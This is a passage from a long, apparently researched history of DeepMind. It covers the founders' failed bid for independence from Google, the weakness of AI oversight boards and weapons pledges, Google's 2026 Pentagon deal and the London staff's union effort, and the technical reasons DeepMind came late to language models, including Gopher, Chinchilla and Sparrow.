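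Losing the inventions was probably the smallest of these problems. DeepMind had published its main methods, so the founders could have rebuilt much of the work from the papers, as outsiders did. The non-solicitation terms would have been a much bigger obstacle, because DeepMind's value lay in a few hundred people who were useful mainly as a group. Individuals could leave, and some did, but the founders' plan depended on most of them moving at once to a new employer with no shares to offer and no TPUs.

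### Pichai's counter-offer and the announcement at Aviemore

The two sides held further meetings in January 2017. Pichai responded to the founders' demands by proposing to split DeepMind's research from its applied work, which produced tools for data centres, phones and hospitals. Google would probably have kept closer control of the applied work and given the researchers more freedom.

The trade made some sense, because Google wanted products and Hassabis cared most about the research. But the boundary would have been hard to draw. DeepMind published WaveNet as a research result that same year, in September 2016, and by October 2017 it was generating the voice of Google's assistant. If the split had come between those dates, each side could have claimed WaveNet. The plan also divided the founders' interests, because Suleyman ran the applied division and Hassabis led the research. And if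 Pichai's objection was that AI was core to Google, it applied more strongly to the research than to an app for kidney patients.

The founders still acted as though they had nearly won. In June 2017 DeepMind held a staff retreat at Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, where its leaders told employees that the laboratory was going to break away from Google. This is among the best-supported episodes in this history, since three people familiar with the event described the announcement to Dastin, and Olson had also reported it in 2021, including the name "global interest company".

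The announcement was also premature, since Google had signed nothing that obliged it to let DeepMind go. The founders may have meant it to make the separation look inevitable, but it put more pressure on them than on Google. If the deal failed, they would have to explain why to their staff, some of whom had perhaps stayed because of the promise. Google had made no such promise and could take its time.

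In July 2017, Britain's data-protection regulator said that the Royal Free Hospital had illegally given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records (Turner and Bergen, 2019, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*). The hospital was legally at fault, and Suleyman apologised for DeepMind's part. This was bad publicity for founders who claimed to be more trustworthy than a corporation, and a sceptic at Google could now ask why a laboratory that had handled hospital records badly should govern itself.

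People aware of the effort told Dastin that Hassabis was meanwhile seeking more ways for DeepMind to make its mark, to help it win autonomy. Three people said that staff had instructions to pick problems so big that solving one could bring a Nobel prize. Google's spokesperson replied that a Nobel had "never been an end in itself". The bid to leave Google may have helped produce AlphaFold, the work Google is now proudest of, though the protein project also had scientific reasons that would have been enough on their own.

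### The term sheet of 2018

The talks recovered, and in 2018 they produced a second term sheet, with $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. The money was presumably to come from Alphabet, since outside funding was part of the plan to leave without Alphabet's consent. This fits Olson's report of the later negotiations, in which two people involved said that Alphabet would have kept funding the laboratory and received an exclusive licence to its technology, provided Alphabet did not use it for weapons or surveillance.

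Such a deal would have given the founders a decade of secure funding without shareholders. It would also have kept the inventions away from Alphabet's rivals, which answers much of the objection that AI was too strategically important to give up.

The price was also reasonable, so it is unlikely to have stopped the deal. Spread evenly, the payments would have been $1.5 billion a year, or $9 billion over six years. The London company's expenses from 2019 to 2024 came to roughly $8 billion, excluding most of the computing for Gemini, so Alphabet spent nearly as much without the deal as it would have with it.

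In Mallaby's account, the negotiation collapsed after Giannandrea left for Apple in April 2018. Giannandrea had run both search and AI at Google, and Pichai divided the job, giving AI to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google Brain. The connection with DeepMind isn't obvious, but the most likely explanation is that losing Google's most senior AI manager to a competitor made Pichai less willing to let another group of AI leaders move further away. Giannandrea may also have been useful to DeepMind's founders as someone who could run Google's own AI without them. This part of the story has a single source, and people involved in a failed negotiation may remember a departure as more decisive than it was.

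Google then carried out part of Pichai's 2017 plan anyway. When it moved the Streams team into a new division, Google Health, in late 2018, Suleyman lost the day-to-day running of the health unit, according to Turner and Bergen. Google had begun to absorb the applied work without giving the researchers independence in exchange.

### Suleyman's exit

In August 2019 Turner and Bergen reported that Suleyman was on leave after controversy over some of the projects Suleyman had led. A spokeswoman said only that the co-founder was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". Insider gave a different reason in 2021, reporting that the leave had begun in July 2019 after employees complained of misconduct. According to Tech Brew's (2021) summary, Insider found complaints over several years about bullying and public humiliation, and at least two incidents that reportedly led to confidential settlements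 of more than $150,000 each. In response, Suleyman acknowledged having driven people too hard.

In December 2019 Google made Suleyman a vice-president for AI policy. Tech Brew described this as a promotion that left two layers of management between him and Pichai. The job came with a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, Google's internal committee for contested AI projects. None of these accounts links the leave or the new job to Project Mario. The effect on the talks is clearer, because Suleyman and Hassabis had recruited Hoffman together, and Suleyman now worked for Google and helped review its projects.

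Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reports Suleyman's later move to Greylock, the venture-capital firm where Hoffman is a partner. In 2022 Suleyman and Hoffman founded Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Inflection was a smaller and more ordinary company than the one the founders had planned for DeepMind, and it had shareholders from the start. It raised $1.3 billion in a single round in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff.

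### The end of the talks in 2021

Olson reported that DeepMind registered two new companies in Britain in 2019 in anticipation of a separation. According to one person, the talks gained new momentum in 2020, and lawyers and managers discussed practical matters such as whether the two sides would keep sharing computer code. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) mentions a partial spin-off and the non-profit structure among the options that DeepMind's leaders had put forward.

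Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Pichai took over the role while continuing to run Google. DeepMind's founders, who had been able to take complaints about Pichai to Page, now had to persuade Pichai himself to approve a separation. Moving DeepMind from Google to Alphabet would now have left it under the same chief executive.

In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that negotiations for a more independent structure were over. Google had ended them. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Two of its members had DeepMind connections, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021): Suleyman, who by then worked for Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. Google would have held a third of the seats on the 3-3-3 board that Harrison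 had proposed.

The news became public on 21 May. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* relays the view from Google's side that independence made no sense after the company had spent so much on the laboratory. The spending alone is a weak argument, since the money is gone whether or not DeepMind leaves. But it had bought staff, research and a place close to Google's engineers, which would keep their value only if Google could use them.

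### Where the accounts differ

| Point | Mallaby | Dastin | Olson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resisted | Pichai, with Page in favour | Porat and other Alphabet executives | Google |
| What Google was ready to discuss | A 3-3-3 board, then $15 billion over ten years | No spin-off at all, after the 2015 reorganisation | Funding in return for an exclusive licence |
| Legal form that DeepMind wanted | Company limited by guarantee | Standalone unit or spin-off | Company limited by guarantee |
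| Announcement at the 2017 retreat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it ended | Second term sheet collapsed after April 2018 | Events overtook it, including Hassabis's promotion in 2023 | Google called off the talks in April 2021 |

The dates can be reconciled because each marks a different event. Mallaby describes when a large deal was last close, Olson when the talks formally ended, and Dastin when the question stopped mattering to Hassabis. Negotiations often go on for years after their best chance has passed, especially if neither side gains by announcing the failure.

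The accounts disagree about who resisted, but Pichai and Porat could both have opposed the plan. Mallaby's witnesses dealt with Pichai directly and would naturally remember the objection they had to answer, while Dastin's informants include people who knew the finance side, which Porat ran at both Google and Alphabet. The claim that Page was in favour is harder to assess. Page and Brin together held a majority of the votes in Alphabet, so if Page had insisted on the 3-3-3 board, Pichai could not have stopped it. Page may have liked the idea but left the decision to Pichai, who had to run the business that would lose the laboratory. Or he may have been more encouraging to the founders than to colleagues afterwards. Either way, his support was too weak to make much difference, and the founders seem to have relied on it for too long.

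Dastin's and Mallaby's accounts conflict most directly on whether Google was ever willing to let DeepMind go. "Out of the question" is hard to reconcile with two term sheets. Perhaps the executives ruled out a full spin-off but would consider partial independence, which describes Harrison's offer fairly well. People at Google may also have held different positions, with the founders negotiating with those who had less power. Google's comment to Dastin doesn't resolve the conflict, since its spokesperson said only that DeepMind had looked for "the best structure to achieve its goals".

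### Why it failed

Google's interest in keeping control is the strongest explanation. The exclusive licence would have protected Google from its rivals, but it would not have let Google decide what DeepMind worked on. That right mattered a great deal in 2023, when Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain to build Gemini. With only a licence, he could have requested the merger but not ordered it, and a board with three outsiders might have refused or taken months to agree. Nobody at Google could have foreseen ChatGPT in 2016, but Pichai was right that AI was central to Google's business and that keeping the power to direct it was in the company's interests, whether or not it was in the public's.

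Google has since accepted a different kind of independence, in which leading researchers leave to start their own company with its support. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation (a company with shareholders whose charter also commits it to a public purpose). Google will invest in it and supply its computing. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at Google DeepMind who had led the AlphaStar project, went too. But Dean left behind the laboratory itself, including its models, its chips and most of its staff, which DeepMind's founders had wanted to take with them.

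Google had more bargaining power and never had to make a hard choice, because without a deal DeepMind remained its subsidiary, which suited Google. Google could set a term sheet aside for a year and lose nothing, while the founders spent that year paying lawyers and losing recruits to OpenAI. DeepMind also had no other income, and until Google waived the loan in 2019, a friendly separation would have required Google to forgive the debt as well as give up its shares. The talks may also have been useful to Google, because researchers who expected independence soon had a reason to stay. No one has produced evidence that Google intended this, and Harrison's offer looks sincere, but the talks would have had this effect either way.

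The founders could have changed the balance of power with Google only by showing that they would leave. They did not, and it is hard to say how much of this was reluctance and how much was necessity. The contracts, the missing $4 billion and the lack of TPUs would have stopped many people. For Hassabis, a main attraction of the 2014 sale had also been an end to fundraising, and the walk-away plan meant asking donors for billions. By 2018 the protein project was producing results, and resigning would have interrupted it, with no certainty that the team could work together again. Years later, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* reported, citing The Information, that Hassabis had considered leaving Google before the 2023 merger. Hassabis stayed then too, although investors would have competed to fund a new laboratory,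 which suggests that the reluctance was real and that better funding in 2017 would not have removed it.

Chance affected the talks, mainly through timing. Giannandrea left for Apple at a bad moment, the hospital ruling came a month after Aviemore, and Suleyman's leave removed one of the two people who had recruited Hoffman. Had Giannandrea stayed, the founders might have had a signed agreement by the end of 2018, which would have put them in a different position when ChatGPT arrived. But these events could hurt the talks only because the talks were still unfinished after two or three years. Google had little reason to finish them, and the founders had no way to make it do so.

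## Would an independent board have held?

If Google had signed, DeepMind would probably have had a board with outside members, but it is far from certain that those members could have stopped anything. Hassabis and Mallaby doubt it, because they think rules cannot foresee the hard cases and boards give way when the pressure is greatest. But the oversight bodies that DeepMind and Google set up had almost no legal power, so their collapse is poor evidence of how a board that could give orders would have behaved.

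### Three attempts at outside oversight

| Body | Members | What it could do | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety board (2015) | Never published; Musk and Hoffman attended the one known meeting | Advise, and perhaps control any future AGI | No known meeting after August 2015 |
| Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health (2016–18) | Nine public figures, including the editor of *The Lancet*, with a former member of parliament as chair | Inspect the health work and publish a yearly report | DeepMind wound it up after Google took over the Streams team |
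| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019) | Eight, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a conservative think tank | Advise, at four planned meetings | Google dissolved it just over a week after announcing it |

A company can also give such a body real authority. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett cites Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram bind the company, alongside a Microsoft committee that only advises. The bodies in the table were advisory, except possibly the safety board. If Hodson's source described the 2014 agreement correctly, an ethics board had sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. But it is unclear whether the people who met at SpaceX were that board, and DeepMind had no AGI for them to control.

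Secrecy weakened the safety board further, because outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping its promise to set it up. The public learned of that promise only through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the board's members or confirm that they had met, according to a Guardian article that the Oxford Martin School republished.

A legal board would have offered some protection against what followed the SpaceX meeting, when Musk and Hoffman backed OpenAI. A director of an English company must avoid conflicts of interest and may not exploit the company's opportunities or confidential information. A director who wanted to fund a competitor would at least have had to resign. As far as anyone has reported, Musk and Hoffman owed DeepMind no such duties.

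The health panel was the most serious of the three. Its members could question staff and publish what they liked, and they paid for outside checks of DeepMind's security. In their second report, in June 2018, they warned that DeepMind Health could gain excessive monopoly power and asked it to explain more clearly how it meant to make money. Five months later Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team. DeepMind had promised in 2016 that it would never link patients' data to Google's products, and it said after the takeover that hospitals still controlled the data. The panel had no vote on the move, and DeepMind then closed it, saying it was the wrong structure for a worldwide business.

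Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, got further on the same subject. It investigated after *New Scientist* revealed in 2016 how much data the Royal Free Hospital was sharing. In 2017 it ruled against the hospital because patients had not been properly told that their records would help to test an app. The hospital had to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the work, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The regulator imposed no fine, and the app stayed in use. But the regulator could demand changes because its powers came from an Act of Parliament, and neither company could close it down.

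Google's employees brought down the 2019 council. More than 2,000 signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member resigned. The council was meant to advise on AI at Google and its subsidiaries, including DeepMind, according to Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company*. Google had picked the members itself and given them no authority, so few people had a reason to defend it once the argument started.

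Internal review had some effect. Schuett credits DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, a panel of its own staff, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold. But the release did not require the committee to stop anything the company badly wanted to do.

### The ban on weapons and surveillance

The weapons pledge is a better test, because Google eventually had strong reasons to break it. Hassabis has said the 2014 promise covered any military or intelligence use of technology "coming out of DeepMind". The quotation appears in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026. Presumably only DeepMind's sellers could have sued over a breach, and the most important of them by then worked for Google.

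Google added a broader promise in 2018. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software that analysed drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI Principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google could still do other military work, and it could rewrite the principles whenever it chose. That year DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision.

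The ban on military use of DeepMind's technology became harder to apply over time. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract barred both companies from refusing service to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. In 2023 the merger with Google Brain made DeepMind's researchers joint builders of Gemini, which Google's cloud business sells. A ban on military use of anything from the laboratory would then have covered Google's main AI product.

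In February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika announced new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. According to Turner, Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google would still weigh benefits against harms, but it would now decide case by case on work it had previously banned.

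A year later, the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their models, without special limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic refused to remove such limits from its existing contract. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI signed a deal that it said protected the same limits. Google also signed a deal in late April. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes that the classified networks where the Pentagon can now use Gemini handle mission planning and weapons targeting.

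The Next Web quotes a clause in Google's contract saying the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control. Lawyers usually write "shall not" for a duty and "should not" for an expectation. The contract also leaves open what counts as appropriate. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that Google reportedly has no veto over how the government uses the models. According to Tom's Hardware, Google must also help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If these reports are right, Google has stated a preference about weapons and surveillance but has little means of enforcing it.

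More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse such a deal, and Google confirmed the deal the next day. The number soon passed 600, about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, whereas close to 5% of Google's staff had signed the Maven letter. Another difference, Fortune (2026) points out, is that Google could now say its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks, as Anthropic had just found out. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

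Turner had tried to change the terms from inside. In the longer essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes gathering about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. By his account, Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who did not reply after junior colleagues did an initial review. Turner has asked readers to treat some of this with caution because they cannot check his descriptions of private conversations.

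Hassabis has said he gave up on making safety "trustless" because he wanted a seat at the table when safety questions came up. Turner replies that the Pentagon contract was as clear a test as that seat will ever get, and that it produced no binding concession. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and there is some evidence for that. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. But the review stopped only one project, and the contract Google signed two months later covers any lawful purpose.

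### The London staff's union bid

Some of the laboratory's London employees then sought a legal say in the question themselves. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the union. Only union members voted, so the 98% doesn't measure opinion across the whole office. The union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists among the aims a right to refuse projects on moral grounds and an independent ethics oversight body. Staff were asking for part of what DeepMind's founders had wanted before Google ended its talks with them five years earlier.

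Google DeepMind declined to recognise two unions, the CWU and Unite, but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise them.

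*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff were waiting for a ballot by 1 December 2026. The union would bargain for about 1,200 people in London if more of them voted yes than no, and its supporters hoped over half the office would vote. They had gained some ground by then. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, resigned in October and made public a contract clause that bars employees for life from disparaging the company. Breese reports that a Google executive told British staff in November that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving.

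Even a large yes vote would not give the staff control over military contracts. British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union only over pay, hours and holiday, unless the two sides agree to cover more. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's refusal to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", and Steinhorn's sources say the company argues that choices about contracts and technologies fall outside the talks. The union would have to win the ethics body through persuasion or the threat of staff leaving. A strike would be legally risky, because the law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions, the allocation of work or dismissals. A right to refuse particular projects is closer to those matters than a demand that Google cancel a contract.

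### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI is the closest thing to a real test of the founders' plan, because its board had the legal power that DeepMind's advisers lacked. OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote that could overrule them. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details, even to OpenAI's staff.

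OpenAI's board lost because the people it depended on could go elsewhere. Microsoft, the main investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Their votes were still valid, but the directors would have achieved little by keeping control of a company that had lost its staff.

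This strongly supports Hassabis's view of boards under pressure, but it is weaker evidence that the legal structure was worthless. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in charge. Under the final October 2025 arrangement, the non-profit owns about a quarter of a new public benefit corporation and appoints its directors. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at first, so this control may mean little from day to day. But the attorneys general had something to enforce only because OpenAI had put its mission into a charity's legal documents in 2015.

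Anthropic, by contrast, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. Under rules published in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale did not by itself end the trust's power, since a special class of shares can survive a listing, as Page and Brin's did at Google. But the company now has many new owners who expect a return, and its share price will fall if the directors slow it down. No public conflict between the trustees and the managers or investors is known, so the trust's strength remains a guess.

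Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is not evidence for or against the trust, because the company's own managers wanted to refuse. It does support Hassabis's claim that the character of the people in charge matters a great deal. But Anthropic also had its limits in a signed contract, which the Pentagon could not change alone, whereas Google had kept its limits in a policy and had already deleted them.

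### How a DeepMind board would have voted

Neither side of the argument seems to have noticed that the three independents on the 3-3-3 board would have had the deciding votes only when DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. Hassabis put his own name to the new principles in February 2025, and if DeepMind's three directors had voted with Alphabet's three, they would have beaten the outsiders 6 to 3. To protect the weapons ban from both groups, the charter would have needed a higher threshold for changing the ban. A threshold of seven votes would have required the support of at least one outsider, and a threshold of eight at least two. None of the published accounts of the talks mentions such a rule.

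Hassabis might have voted differently as the head of a separate company, since in 2025 he reported to Pichai and ran the AI work that Google's products depended on. The licence Olson described, with its ban on weapons and surveillance, would have made it easier for him to hold out. Alphabet could not have changed the ban alone, because it would have been part of a contract between two separate companies, and DeepMind could have sued over a breach. Google could still have sold the Pentagon a model built by Google Brain, but DeepMind would not have been involved.

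Money would have put the most pressure on the board. If the $15 billion over ten years had started in 2018, it would have run out in 2028, so in April 2026 the directors would have been about to negotiate a renewal with the customer they were refusing. By then, training a leading model cost far more than anyone had planned for. Alphabet could also have done what Microsoft did at OpenAI and offered DeepMind's researchers jobs with better computers, unless the separation agreement stopped it from hiring them. Without shares, DeepMind's staff would have had less to lose than OpenAI's from a fight with the board, but also less reason to stay.

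Much would have depended on details that the founders do not seem to have settled. In an English company limited by guarantee, the members can remove a director by a simple majority vote, so the choice of members matters even more than the choice of directors. No public official checks that such a company keeps to its purpose unless it registers as a charity or takes another regulated form. Two attorneys general oversaw OpenAI's commitment to its mission, but DeepMind would have answered only to its own members, who might have been the founders and their friends.

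The claim that no structure would have worked is too strong, though it is probably right about the biggest decision, whether to join the race when ChatGPT appeared. A board that told DeepMind to stay out would have faced opposition from its funder, its chief executive and many of its staff at once, and OpenAI's directors lost to a similar combination. A narrower promise, such as the weapons ban, had a better chance because it was easy to define, many employees supported it, and a contract could have fixed it in advance. Turner, who doubts that people with good intentions will reliably hold firm, similarly wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, followed by legislation.

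Trust in a person also protects only while that person has the job. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026, and according to Fortune (2026), employees wondered whether he would keep real influence. The blog post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes how, a few weeks earlier, he had asked for a new US standards body for the leading AI laboratories. His model was FINRA, which has the legal power to set rules for American stockbrokers and to fine or expel those who break them. Such a body would bind Google's competitors as well as Google, which no DeepMind board could have done, and it would not need Google's permission to exist.

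## Why DeepMind was late to language models

DeepMind had no public chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. It ran on a transformer, a type of neural network that Google's own researchers had published in 2017, and DeepMind had already been training strong language models for two years when ChatGPT came out.

DeepMind started on large language models later than OpenAI did, and once it had caught up, it did not offer one to the public. Most of the usual explanations fit one of these delays better than the other.

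### The transformer

Earlier networks for language read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so a computer could not start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of this queue. Their network compares every word with every other word at once. It gives each word three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To interpret a word, it multiplies that word's query by the keys of all the words, which produces a score for each, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is the weighted average of the values:

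Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired", the scaled scores for "it" might be 2 for "dog", 1 for "ball" and 0 for "dropped". Ignoring the other words, softmax turns these scores into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network's representation of "it" draws mostly on "dog".

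This design suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The largest version learned to translate English into French in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and it beat every earlier single model. For text prediction, the network masks the later words so it can train on predicting the next word at every position in a passage at once. OpenAI built its GPT models this way. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-3, in May 2020, had 175 billion.

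### Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow

DeepMind trained its answer to GPT-3 in November and December 2020 but did not publish it for another year. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books, news and code. It beat the best earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and about 90% for human experts. In September 2021, when DeepMind already had the model, a panel of forecasters expected a score like that between June 2022 and June 2023.

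Gopher could also hold a conversation if its input began with a description of a polite assistant, but it was unreliable. It named the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open tennis, denied that French is spoken in any South American country (it is spoken in French Guiana, a French territory), and then replied that it had no doubts about its answers. DeepMind tried training it further on 5 billion tokens of dialogue. In 1,400 comparisons, people liked the further-trained model no better than the original.

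Chinchilla, which followed in March 2022, was DeepMind's most influential language result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. The computing needed is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the error in predicting text with a formula:

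Error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it trains on more text, so using all the computing to increase only one of them is wasteful. OpenAI researchers had earlier advised developers with ten times the computing to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should each grow by about 3.2 times. They attributed the difference partly to OpenAI's use of one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they were.

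| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla took about as much computing to train as Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU. With a quarter of the parameters, it was also much cheaper to run. Developers still use 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point, but many now deliberately go far beyond it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they do so to get a small model that is cheap to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule suggests.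 The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which cleaner data lowered the best ratio.

DeepMind then turned Chinchilla into a chatbot called Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, from September 2022, explains the method. People compared pairs of answers and tried to trick the program into breaking rules from a list. Other networks learned to predict people's judgements, and those predictions became the reward for RL. For factual questions, Sparrow could write a Google search query and base its answer on the results. Its evidence supported its answers to such questions 78% of the time. People trying to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of attempts.

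ChatGPT came out about two months later. OpenAI had also trained it with human ratings and RL, but, as The Independent's *DeepMind's AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* pointed out, it could not search the web or cite sources. Search, citations and training on human ratings have since become standard in chatbots, including Gemini, but DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public.

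### The conviction that reinforcement learning came first

DeepMind's founders doubted from the start that language was the route to intelligence. Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes their original business plan, in which they rejected the idea "that language is intelligence expressed." The plan is better evidence of their early views than Hassabis's statements since ChatGPT, because they wrote it before language models succeeded.

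Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for his doubts. The first was what researchers call the grounding problem. A program that had read all of Wikipedia would know a great deal, but it might not understand that a dropped glass will smash, or have any sense of the glass's weight. Second, Hassabis thought the variety of human life was close to infinite, so no amount of text could cover it. An agent that acts in a game or through a robot avoids the first problem because it learns from the results of its actions. A laboratory that thought this way saw predicting text as secondary. Silver and colleagues still made a version of this case in 2021, arguing that reward could be enough.

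The founders had also seen their own approach succeed after a long struggle. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford GSB that for months the Atari program could not win a single point at Pong, while the company was running out of money. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. Having been right when most of their field was sceptical may have made the founders slow to accept that the field had found something better.

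Hassabis now says he misjudged both points. The internet's roughly fourteen trillion words turned out to capture most of what people do, and the people who rate a chatbot's answers pass on some of their own experience of the world. The claim about raters is doubtful, because Gopher chose correctly on 82% of PIQA, a two-choice test about everyday physical tasks, without any training from human raters. It probably learned about the physical world from its training text, which was written by people with experience of it.

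But the doubts were reasonable in 2021. Gopher scored 23.7% on high-school mathematics, no better than guessing among four answers, and did worse than some of its smaller versions. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that size alone would bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematics and logic. Models became much better at mathematics when developers added RL to text prediction, so DeepMind was right that prediction was missing something, but it mistakenly thought it could leave prediction until later.

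According to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis and his colleagues also looked down on OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering, and DeepMind fell behind because around 2019 it underrated scaling laws, the regular improvements that come from more data and computing. In a February 2023 interview with a Swiss newspaper, Hassabis still called the solution to language "inelegant", but said DeepMind was building on it too because it gave the best results (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*).

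Hassabis's response to an offer from OpenAI in about 2019 shows how confident he was in DeepMind's lead. Four people familiar with the episode described it to Dastin of Reuters. Two of them said that an OpenAI executive suggested over dinner in Silicon Valley that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. OpenAI had made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, which said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close to AGI first. Hassabis preferred to go on alone. Accepting would probably not have brought DeepMind to language models any sooner, because the arrangement would have applied only when AGI was near. It might have made the race that followed less intense, but Google would have had to agree, and OpenAI took its first billion dollars from Microsoft that same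 year.

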